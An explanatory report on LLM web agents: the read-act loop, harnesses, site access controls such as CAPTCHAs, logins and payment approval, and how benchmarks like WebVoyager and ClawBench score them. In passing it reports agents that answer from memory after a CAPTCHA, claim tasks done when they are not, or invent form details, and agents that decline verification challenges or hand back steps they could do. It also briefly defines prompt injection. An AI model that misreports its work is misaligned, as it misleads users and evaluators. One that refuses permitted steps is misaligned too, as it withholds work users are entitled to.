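# Language-model agents on the web: how well they complete tasks, and the access controls that stop them

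## What is a web agent, and what can stop it from finishing a task?

A web agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that operates a web browser by repeatedly reading the page, choosing an action such as a click, and reading the result. People give web agents read-only tasks, which only involve finding information, and state-changing tasks, which alter something on a site, such as an order, a booking or an account setting. Most websites are designed for human users and guard many steps with access controls, which are checks on who or what may proceed. These range from a puzzle on the front page to a bank's request to approve a payment, and they can stop a web agent from finishing even a simple task that its model is good enough to do.

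The main consumer agents of late 2026 include OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse. OpenAI calls Dots "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, describes Muse as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. Claude in Chrome and auto browse both work inside the Chrome browser.

### How the loop works

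A site sends the browser a page as HTML, the markup language for web pages. The browser builds a tree of objects from the HTML, called the document object model (DOM), and draws the image that a person sees. It also derives an accessibility tree, a simpler outline for screen readers that gives the name and role of each button, link and text field. A web agent's model can receive any of these. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a security study, sorts agents by whether they receive structured text, a screenshot, or both.

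A text version of a page lets the model identify each element exactly. In a sample from *SCUBA* (2025), a test on the business software Salesforce, the page appears as a numbered list in which item 10 is a "View profile" button and item 15 is a search field. To use the field, the model only has to give its number. A screenshot keeps the page's layout, but the model must work out where on the screen its target is.

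An agent can miss information whether it reads the DOM or a screenshot. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) reports several examples from building an agent that works from screenshots. Some sites hide digits behind custom fonts, so a figure that is readable on the screen is gibberish in the DOM. Conversely, the options in a standard drop-down menu never appear in the screenshot, because the browser draws them outside the page. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.

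Many agents receive both text and a picture of the page. At every step in *ANGLER* (2026), a test of agents under attack, the model receives the user's task, the page's address, its previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses browser-use, a common software tool that also supplies the open tabs, the scroll position, a memory of earlier steps and the number of steps taken out of the number allowed.

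The model outputs a short text that names an action, usually from a small set. *ANGLER* allows ten types of action, such as clicking, entering text and scrolling, and the model cannot open a new tab or leave the site. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark in less common languages, lets the model fill in and submit a whole checkout form in one action. *EntWorld* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes "stop" among the actions.

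Software outside the model then carries out the choice. In *WEBSERV* (2025), an environment for training agents, that software confirms that the target still responds, scrolls to it, performs the action, and waits for page and network activity to stop before capturing the next view. If the model chooses an impossible action, such as clicking an element that does not exist, *LoWAgent* returns an error message with the next view. The loop then repeats on the new page until the agent completes the task, cannot make progress, or chooses to stop. Many systems also cap the number of steps, and one of Han's runs reached its 40-step limit while typing a stray string of characters into a search box.

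The model reads the text of a page along with the user's instructions, so an attacker can plant text in a page or message that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

### What the harness contributes

The harness is the software that shows pages to the model and carries out its clicks and typing. Han divides the harness's work at each step into four stages: turning the model's reply into an action, performing the action on the page, reporting what happened, and showing the model what it needs for the next decision. A fault at any stage can look like bad reasoning by the model. Han's agent at first landed every click at three quarters of the intended coordinates, because the service running the model shrank each screenshot before the model saw it and the harness did not correct for this. After several changes, including this correction,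 the agent solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. In another case, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported no detectable change and the model abandoned the action.

Han entered the agent four times in a 2026 competition with 100 hidden tasks on live websites, using Claude Opus 4.6 each time. The score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100. Han concedes that live sites vary from run to run, and this is one developer's experience in one contest, where every task was read-only and none involved buying anything. Still, a 26-point gain with the same model is a good reason to treat any agent's score as the joint product of its model and its harness.

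The harness also determines whose browser the agent uses, and therefore which access controls it meets. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser with the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic also offers a separate browser, which doesn't use the user's own tabs and logins unless the user chooses otherwise, according to its *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports, and Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine.

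According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, an agent running in the user's own browser can reach every site where the user is already signed in. An agent in a remote browser can keep working after the user shuts the laptop, but if a site asks for a sign-in, it stops until the user takes over.

### One errand, from the front page to the order

Suppose a washing machine leaks, and its owner asks a web agent to order a new door seal from an online parts shop. Google demonstrated a similar errand in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, used auto browse to reorder a gray jacket. The agent asked her permission to log in, got her credentials from Google's password manager, found the jacket, put it in the cart and completed the purchase. But companies choose the sites for their own demonstrations, while the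 washing machine's owner has to use whichever shop has the seal in stock.

The agent begins by loading the shop's front page, where it may encounter a bot check. Sites use these visible or hidden tests to try to tell automated visitors from people. A CAPTCHA is a visible bot check that asks the visitor to solve a puzzle or perform a gesture. Because a web agent is automated, bot checks can stop it even when a paying customer has sent it.

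Some filters now distinguish agents that act for a person from other automated visitors. Cloudflare, a network company that serves more than 20% of web domains, introduced a classification of automated visitors in July 2026. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, define "Agent" traffic as automation that acts on a person's behalf, and they list "Transact", for checkout actions, as a separate behaviour. They also announced that from 15 September, domains new to Cloudflare would still block Agent traffic by default on pages that display ads. A parts shop that makes its money from sales may display no ads, in which case this default would not apply.

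*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) gives other reasons an agent can fail to get in: security rules, being mistaken for a scraper (a program that copies content in bulk), and deliberate bans. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with barriers, adds regional blocks, which depend on where a visitor connects from, and ordinary outages, which involve no check on the visitor.

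Once inside, the agent types the machine's model number into the search box and compares seals. This step only reads pages and seldom meets an access control, apart from limits on how many pages a visitor may request in a given time. The agent is more likely to fail by choosing a seal for a machine with a similar number. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) documents a subtler problem, pages that come with the web's standard success code but contain only a bot challenge or an empty shell, such as a product grid that reads "Loading". An agent that mistakes such a page for real search results could tell the owner that the shop does not stock the part.

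The agent has to sign in to use the owner's saved address. A password tests whether the visitor knows a secret. The owner may already have a session open in the browser, though sessions expire. Otherwise, a password manager can help. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. Google's manager signs the agent in without sharing the password with it, and the user can withdraw Google's permission site by site. This partly resembles a delegated credential, a limited, revocable permission issued to an agent in place of the user's own password or card. But the agent still uses the owner's login, and the shop may not be able to tell the two apart.

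The agent next fills in the order form with the quantity, delivery address and shipping method. This step depends mostly on the agent's competence, and Google warns that its agent may put the wrong quantity in the cart. But a shop may also place a CAPTCHA beside the form, or require a new customer to open an account and accept its terms of service. Accepting terms is a matter of consent, and Google's agent may ask the user to open the account and accept the terms themselves.

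The shop may now want to verify the customer. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone, which tests whether the visitor has a particular device. Sites often ask for it straight after the password, though some ask only when an order is unusual. An identity check requires proof of the customer's legal identity, such as a passport. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. Buying a door seal doesn't require an identity check, but if the owner wants to pay in instalments, the lender may well have to establish who is borrowing.

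At the payment step, the agent enters or selects a card, and the bank that issued it may ask the cardholder to approve the charge. The bank is checking that the cardholder consents to this payment, often indirectly, by asking for a secret or a device that only the cardholder should have. Agent developers also add their own approvals at this step. Ortiz writes that OpenAI's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, and Google lists finalising a financial transaction among the steps its agent may hand back to the user.

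The last step is clicking the button that places the order. By this point the shop has usually run all its checks, and any remaining control is on the agent's side. This may be a confirmation step, where the agent must ask its user before it acts, or a handover, where the agent stops and the user completes the step. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". After the click, the agent still has to read the resulting page correctly. Google warns that its agent may report a task as done when it is not.

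### Could not, was not allowed to, or chose to stop

If the door seal never arrives, there are three possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

The agent may have been unable to do a step, for example because it misread the model number or clicked in the wrong place. The fault can be in the language model or in the harness, and better engineering reduces both kinds.

The shop or the bank may have refused to let the agent proceed. A stronger model has no more right to proceed than a weaker one, so if the agent should be let through, whoever runs the check has to permit it.

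An agent may also stop at a step that it could have attempted. Sometimes the model declines, and sometimes the developer has written a rule that returns the step to the user. In these cases, the developer or the user can fix the problem, which may be only that the user hasn't answered a request for confirmation.

Published tests often blur these causes. *FocusMem* (2026) draws one of the lines with some care. It has a reviewer go through an agent's complete run and decide whether the site obstructed it or the agent was simply bad at the task. A login page counts as an obstruction only if the task needs what lies behind it and the site offers no way in as a guest. The list of obstructions also includes human-verification challenges, "access denied" pages, regional blocks and sites that fail to load. (A site that fails to load has refused nobody, so even this category mixes prohibition with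 bad luck.)

Other studies separate the agent's own failures from outside obstacles differently, or not at all. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a proposal for more consistent testing, reviewed earlier evaluations and found that some counted CAPTCHAs and server downtime as agent failures, while others did not report them. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how sites can identify agents, some agents declined human-verification challenges, citing safety guidelines, while others tried and failed. The study recorded the refusals as "blocked", which would ordinarily suggest that the site had stopped the agent.

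A single run can also give the wrong impression of what stopped the agent, or whether anything did. An early version of Han's agent met a CAPTCHA and then answered the question from memory. A grader who saw only the answer would not have known that the site had stopped the agent. Google's list of auto browse mistakes includes asking the user to take over a step that the agent can normally do, which looks to the user just like a deliberate safeguard.

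## How is web performance measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Developers give an agent several hundred tasks and report the percentage it completes, because a single run can be misleading. That percentage depends on where the tasks take place, what counts as completing one, and who judges the result. Researchers first tested agents on recorded pages, then on working copies of websites, and then on the live web. Tasks on the live web are the most realistic but also the hardest to grade with certainty.

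### Recorded pages and hosted copies

Mind2Web, a dataset that Deng and colleagues released in 2023, contains tasks that people carried out on real websites, along with saved copies of the pages. The agent chooses an action on each saved page and gets credit for choosing what the person chose. This makes grading simple, but Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the agent cannot explore, because the saved pages cover only parts of each site. An agent that takes a different but workable route gets no credit. The saved pages also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated solution.

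WebArena, also from 2023, is a sandboxed benchmark, meaning it tests agents on copies of websites that the testers host and control. It has 812 tasks on five sites, including a shop and a discussion forum. The agent can click anywhere and place orders, since no real shop receives them. A program grades each run by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one or by checking what the agent changed.

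Automated grading can also be wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), a technical report on a computer-use agent, describes 176 WebArena tasks that accept any answer containing a required phrase, and 45 that demand an exact match. These rules can pass a wrong answer that includes the phrase or fail a right answer because of its wording. The agent's developers also corrected 71 tasks with faulty labels. In one, the stored answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21.

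On balance, WebArena's scoring rules seem to have been too strict. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier study in which human reviewers passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena runs, while the benchmark's rules passed 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%.

According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena released in 2025, has audited tasks and reference answers, and its grading programs always give the same verdict on the same run. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks, because its researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require.

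The other fix is to have people check the program's grades. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which uses a smaller version of the test, reviewers re-examined every failed run and changed the grade only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. They kept both the raw and the corrected scores, which is good practice. But because they reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise a score.

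*REAL*, a 2025 benchmark by Garg, Caples and colleagues, tests agents on copies of 11 familiar consumer sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Uber. If a task changes something on the site, a program compares the stored data before and after the run, and every expected change must match exactly. If the task is a question, a language model marks the answer against a rubric. Some tasks must pass both checks. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the 112 tasks when run in the benchmark's standard harness.

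Agents in REAL start out signed in and face no CAPTCHAs, and WebArena also leaves CAPTCHAs out. Scores on these copies of websites therefore measure what an agent can do once it is inside a site, but not how often it could get into a real one.

### Live sites and the WebVoyager scores

WebVoyager, which He and colleagues released in 2024, is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live public websites, such as Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com. These sites change and can block the agent. The original agent completed 44% of the tasks from page text and 57% with screenshots. By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores between 80% and 90%.

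*Emergence WebVoyager* compares how developers arrived at their scores. The table gives a selection.

| Agent | Tasks counted | Who judged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | A model, then people checked every run | 82% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Unknown number removed | Three people per task, by majority | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | 85.8% |
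| Operator (OpenAI) | Unknown number removed | Unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, then people rechecked failures | 89% |

Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, according to *Emergence WebVoyager*. If the agent had failed all 55, it would have scored about 81% on the full set instead of 89%. Browser Use's reviewers also rechecked only the runs that the automatic judge had marked as failures or as unknown, so any mistaken passes remained. Skyvern made some tasks easier. For example, it lowered the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5.

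*Emergence WebVoyager* also proposes a revised test of 535 tasks. Each task names the site the agent must use. More than 75 of the original tasks contain fixed dates, most now in the past, so in the revised test a script sets any dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve CAPTCHAs so that bot checks do not count against the agent. Operator scored 68.6% on the revised test, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com.

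The drop from 87% to 68.6% does not prove that OpenAI's figure was inflated by that amount, because the revised test replaces easy questions with harder ones and fails an agent that finds the answer on a different site. The test also comes from researchers at Emergence AI, which makes the rival Agent-E. The comparison does show that "87% on WebVoyager" was never a precise claim, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which tasks the company removed or who judged the results.

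Xue and colleagues had already found a larger discrepancy in April 2025. They ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people grade each run. Browser Use, which had a reported score of 89% on WebVoyager, completed 30.0% of the tasks. Agent-E completed 28.0% and Operator 61.3%. Anthropic's agent completed 29.0% with Claude 3.5 and 56.3% with Claude 3.7. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, completed 30.7%, about the same as three of the later agents.

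Part of the explanation is that WebVoyager was easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a minimal agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. They also told the six main agents not to use Google Search, which made the new test harder. The retest therefore shows that a high WebVoyager score was weak evidence of skill at operating websites, not that developers had misreported their results.

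### When a language model is the judge

Grading by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. According to Steel, which tracks agents' scores, the WebVoyager paper reported that its automatic judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time. When Xue and colleagues applied the same method to newer agents, agreement was 73.9% with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with o4-mini. The main problem was that the judge often accepted made-up claims in the agent's final answer.

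Xue and colleagues proposed a replacement called WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the relevant ones. It then uses those screenshots and the list of the agent's actions to judge whether the agent completed the task. Agreement with human judgments rose to 85.7% with o4-mini. But WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer, because such answers are unreliable. It could therefore pass an agent that opened the right page but told its user the wrong price.

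The choice of judge can change an agent's score by more than the gap between rival products. Human reviewers judged 61.3% of Operator's runs on Online-Mind2Web successful. For the same runs, WebJudge gave a success rate of 71.8% using GPT-4o and 58.3% using o4-mini.

More recent judges do better, at least on some tests. *Back to Basics* includes an audit of 120 runs on its own set of 65 imitation websites. A model judge (Gemini 3.5 Flash) matched a human reviewer on 92.2% of outcomes, and rule-based programs matched on 88.9%. Two human reviewers agreed on 93.2% of the runs that neither had marked as unsure. A good model judge may therefore be about as reliable as a second person, though this judge could also read the sites' logs, which nobody has on the live web.

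### The best scores of 2026

Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking of 16 April 2026 puts Browser Use Cloud first, at 97.0% with Browser Use's own bu-max agent. It also lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0% with OpenAI's built-in computer-use tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.53% in a harness called Agent Browser Protocol. All of these scores predate the current models.

There are good reasons to doubt the ranking. Browser Use published the data behind its score, and notes that OpenAI did not publish its judge, its harness or its results on individual tasks. But Browser Use lists Agent Browser Protocol at 86% and TinyFish at 81%, while Steel lists TinyFish at 90.0%. Browser Use also credits its result partly to "the stealthiest browser infrastructure", so some of its 97% may reflect better access to sites rather than better use of them.

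Independent results are much lower and older. A Princeton team runs the agents itself and publishes the results in *Online Mind2Web*. The best score is 42.33%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. The same model scored 32.00% in the Browser-Use harness, so changing the harness alone made a difference of about ten points. The team has paused adding models, and its newest model dates from August 2025. The gap between 42% and 97% reflects several generations of models, different harnesses and possibly different judges, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the published figures. Agents have surely improved a great deal, but exactly how much is uncertain.

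As of late 2026, WebArena-Verified appears to have no public leading score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives no WebArena result. For the original WebArena, Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*, a list compiled from papers, shows Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.8% in April 2026, in a research team's own harness. Two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 36% and 31.5% in the BrowserGym harness.

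OSWorld-Verified covers the whole desktop, including spreadsheets, email and image editing as well as the Chrome browser. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the OSWorld team's own results as of 7 August 2026. Among models that work from screenshots alone, the best score rose from 43.9% in July 2025, by Claude Sonnet 4, to 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5 in one run of up to 100 steps per task. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by running code, reached 90.2%. The same team ran these tests under consistent settings, so they are better evidence of progress than the Online-Mind2Web ranking, though only some of the tasks involve the web.

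OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld. The score includes partial credit and comes from a subset of tasks that works without internet access, so the agent could not have encountered a live site's bot checks.

### Long tasks on live sites

Online-Mind2Web classes a task as hard if a person needs 11 or more steps. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sets much longer tasks. Its 200 tasks run on live sites, and their instructions average 272 words. The researchers assembled 90 from participants' browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves, and used a language model to generate the other 80, which people then reviewed. In one task, the agent must plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, accommodation and local food.

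Each task has 3 to 12 requirements, which a model judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) checks one at a time. An agent completes a task only if it meets all of them. The best agent in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 44.5% of tasks using a harness taken from OSWorld. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI reported 93% on Online-Mind2Web, completed 33.5% of tasks.

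Jang and colleagues found that checking each requirement separately matched human verdicts on 92.6% of 120 runs, compared with 75.2% for a judge that graded each run as a whole. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the human graders also marked one requirement at a time.

The low score on hard tasks is partly due to a limit of 100 steps per task. Running 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50. The agent hit the limit on 39% of tasks, and it completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200. But it also used its steps poorly, and in 6 of the 12 runs where it met none of the requirements, it kept gathering information and never started the document it was supposed to produce.

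Long tasks are also hard because each added interaction is another chance to fail, so an agent can do almost perfectly on a short test and poorly on a long one. *Back to Basics* breaks tasks into basic interactions, such as setting a filter or submitting a form. Ten small open models completed an average of 62% of tasks with one interaction. Their success rate on tasks with *n* interactions was close to 0.62 to the power *n*, or about 38% for two and 24% for three. If the same pattern holds for stronger agents, one that gets each interaction right 98% of the time will still fail a third of tasks with 20 interactions.

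### What removing tasks does to a score

A task on a live site can become impossible if the site changes or blocks the tester. Counting such tasks penalises the agent for something outside its control, but letting testers remove them gives testers a way to raise the score. *Back to Basics* is unusually transparent because it reports results for one version of its agent on both the full and the reduced task sets.

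That agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks, or about 388 successes. The researchers then removed 107 tasks. Earlier developers had treated 48 of these as impossible, and 16 had outdated wording. The other 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, where the researchers' browser faced a bot check on nearly every visit. The judge had counted 17 of the 107 as successes. Removing them all left 371 successes in 536 tasks, which raised the same agent's score by nearly nine points, to 69.2%.

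On Online-Mind2Web the researchers removed 20 of the 300 tasks, and the score moved only from 25.7% to 26.1%. The difference follows from a simple identity:

score on kept tasks − score on all tasks = share of tasks removed × (success rate on kept tasks − success rate on removed tasks)

For WebVoyager, 16.6% of tasks were removed. The agent succeeded at 69.2% of the kept tasks but only 15.9% of the removed ones, a gap of 53.3 points. Multiplying that gap by the share removed gives 8.9 points. For Online-Mind2Web, 6.7% of tasks were removed. The published percentages imply that the agent succeeded at about 4 of those 20 tasks, or 20%, not far below its 26.1% on the rest. The same calculation gives 0.4 points.

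The score on Online-Mind2Web therefore changed little partly because the agent was weak and would have failed most of the blocked tasks anyway. If an agent completed 90% of the kept tasks and 20% of the 20 removed tasks, removing those tasks would raise its score by 4.7 points. The treatment of blocked sites will matter more as agents improve.

The researchers removed a site from Online-Mind2Web if, over two complete passes through the test, at least half of the runs on that site ended with the agent reporting that the site had blocked it. They did not count a CAPTCHA at a login or sign-up page, since the task might not need an account. They removed whole sites rather than individual runs, and used the same reduced set for every agent. They removed nine sites, including Target, CVS and Google Shopping.

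This rule prevents the researchers from discarding tasks just because their agent failed them, but it has two weaknesses. Most of the nine sites had only one task, and therefore two runs, so one blocked run was enough to remove the site. The rule also relies on the agent's own final answer, so an agent that meets a CAPTCHA and then answers from memory, as an early version of Han's did, would not add to the count.

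Bot checks can also start blocking tasks that used to work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, reported in November that some websites in OSWorld-Verified had recently adopted more aggressive bot detection. They left out nine of the 369 tasks, eight because they need a Google Drive account and one, on Tripadvisor, because of a bot check. One task accounts for less than 0.3 percentage points of the score, so bot checks have barely affected OSWorld scores so far.

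Many blocked sites never count toward a score because researchers exclude them before testing. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web. For *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 139 popular websites and dropped 31 that blocked automated visitors or required a login. The tasks on the remaining 108 involve several sites and awkward controls such as maps and sliders, and the best of eight agents completed 8.0% of them. Excluding blocked sites is reasonable if the aim is to measure competence, but users may need those sites, so these tests overstate how often an agent would finish an ordinary errand.

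### Before comparing two scores

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the agents attempted the same tasks on similar dates and were scored by the same judge. Even then, several settings, such as the number of steps allowed, can produce large differences. In the results that Yutori reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

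Partial credit can matter even more. Steel lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, and at 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic had also modified some tasks and the grading. The stricter figure is the relevant one for someone who wants an order placed, because having the right item in the cart is of little use if the agent never places the order.

Small differences between agents' scores may be due to chance. *Back to Basics* kept 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and its main agent scored 33.9% on them, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Two agents that score a few points apart on a test of this size may be equally good. Many published scores also come from a single run.

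What a score shows also depends on what the tasks ask for. Jang and colleagues deliberately left purchases and form submissions out of *Odysseys*, because an agent on a live site would be placing real orders. A high score on such a test is evidence that an agent can find the right product, but not that it can buy it. Benchmarks such as ClawBench and Web Bench are meant to test that.

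## How often do agents complete tasks that change something on a real site?

Agents fail at orders, bookings and applications on live sites far more often than at finding information, but their failure rate depends heavily on the harness. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 state-changing tasks in April 2026, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%. By late May, the same model had completed 56.9% of the same tasks in a different harness. Both results predate the models now in wide use.

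### Testing a purchase without buying anything

ClawBench covers 144 live websites and 15 areas of everyday life, including food delivery, insurance quotes, job applications and pet care. Participants listed sites they use regularly and proposed tasks that involve submitting something. In one task, the agent must order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts" (project notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*).

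Zhang and colleagues block these orders before they reach the site, because real restaurants would otherwise have to cook them. A browser places an order by sending the site a request. For each task, a person first worked through the whole process in the test browser, and the researchers marked the request that would make the order, booking or application final. When an agent's browser sends a matching request, the test software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything earlier, including searches, logins and the site's own checks on the form, happens on the real site. During the human runs, the software caught every marked request that the person reached and blocked no ordinary browsing.

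Each agent acts for an invented user, Alex Green, and receives Alex's address, CV, email account and a fake payment card. Its instructions give it full authority to log in, open accounts and submit forms, and tell it not to ask for confirmation. It starts in a new browser with no saved logins. It has 30 minutes, while the people who recorded the reference runs took a median of about four and a half.

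A model, again Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judges each run against the human one, using the video, screenshots, network traffic, and the agent's messages and actions. A run passes if the agent reaches the final request with the right details, or if it does everything correctly up to a phone-verification step and stops there. An agent that cannot get past a CAPTCHA fails, whereas *Back to Basics* removed sites that blocked its browser.

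Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewers passed 13, but their verdicts differed on 23, so they did not agree on a single success. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewers more often, 92% of the time. The same arithmetic implies that the judge and the reviewers both accepted 47 of Sonnet's runs, out of 51 that the judge passed and 53 that the reviewers passed. Sonnet's score is therefore fairly reliable, and there is no sign that the judge favoured its own model. GPT-5.4's score is low whether the judge or the reviewers grade it, but the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which tasks it completed.

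A pass is also weaker evidence than the design suggests. The eight models' scores add up to 215 passes, but the interceptor caught a final request in only 111 runs, so at least 104 passes depend on the judge's assessment of a run with no captured submission. Some of these agents may have stopped at phone verification, which the rules allow. Others may have been working on tasks that need a valid card. For those tasks, according to Ecosyste.ms, the interceptor looks for a placeholder that matches no request.

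### The April scores

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Median browser tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 16 |

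All eight models ran in a harness called OpenClaw. With 153 tasks, a score of one third has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so the ranking of Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 relative to each other is unreliable. Sonnet did best on social tasks, completing 6 of 8. It completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks but none of the 8 job-search tasks.

GPT-5.4's median run had four tool calls and no outgoing network requests, so in at least half of its runs the browser never loaded a page. The model ended the session itself in 85 of the 153 runs. Whatever the cause, its 6.5% result doesn't measure how well it operates websites. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 runs, and GLM-5 ran out of time in 69.

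Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any of the eight models, and no task was solved by all of them. If each model's failures had been spread at random across the tasks, all eight would have failed on only about 31. So the models tended to fail on the same tasks, even though a person had completed every one of them in the same test browser.

### A different harness, and a second set of tasks

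The ClawBench team later ran the original 153 tasks in another harness, Hermes, and graded them by the original rules. Ecosyste.ms lists Claude Opus 4.6 first at 61.4%, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 56.9%. Haiku 4.5 rose from 18.3% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 6.5% to 25.5%. Live sites change over a few weeks, so the harness may not explain all of the improvement, but Sonnet's gain of 36 tasks is far more than chance would explain. The project notes still give 33.3% as the top score, so people who quote ClawBench from its introduction will understate what agents could already do in May.

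The team also wrote a second set of 130 tasks, which span 63 platforms according to the project's leaderboard, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*. An agent passes only if the interceptor catches a final request of the right kind and a model judge (DeepSeek V4 Pro) then finds that the request's contents do what the user asked. This fixes the weakness in the first version, which let an agent pass without submitting anything.

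Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the second set of tasks in May, submitting a final request in 71 of the 130. A lenient judge, which accepts anything that does not contradict the instructions, passed 58 of these, or 44.6% of all tasks. A strict judge, which fails anything ambiguous, passed 32, or 24.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% with the lenient judge and 18.5% with the strict one.

Whether a submission is correct matters a good deal to the user. Even under the lenient rule, 13 of Opus 4.7's 71 submissions were wrong, and without the interceptor each could have become a real order or application. If an agent stops before the final button, the user can still finish the task.

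The harness problem is worse on the second set. GLM-5.1 passed 45 of 130 tasks in Hermes and none in OpenClaw, where the interceptor caught no requests. A model that can complete a third of the tasks in one harness should complete at least one in the other, so this looks like a technical fault. The published records have also been inconsistent. In May, PyPI's *clawbench-eval* (2026), the benchmark's software download page, listed GLM-5.1 in Hermes with an interception rate of 48.5% and a pass rate of 18.5%. TIGER-Lab's leaderboard listed the same two figures for a different model in OpenClaw.

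The closest result for a newer, stronger model comes from a vendor, Browser Use. It reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks on the company's own live-web test, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5, at a total cost of $580.87. The test mixes form filling with searching and extracting information, so 80% is not a success rate for purchases. The result still suggests that the scores from April and May understate what current models can do.

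### Why Sonnet's runs failed

Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed OpenClaw runs and tagged each with one or more causes.

| Cause | Tags |
|---|---|
| Met a bot check | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions in a loop | 3 |
| Invented details for a form | 2 |

The 29 tags cover 26 runs, so the causes overlap slightly. The sample is small. If it were random, the true share of Sonnet's failures involving a bot check could be from about 17% to 50%.

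The wrong products, loops and invented details are failures of competence. In one loop on Airbnb, the agent performed 1,204 actions before time ran out. In the eight bot checks, the site refused the agent. Login failures are harder to classify, because the agent may be unable to use the form or the site may be refusing the agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Instacart, where the agent entered an email address and went no further. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a test of shops instead of agents, notes the same ambiguity in live-site failures generally.

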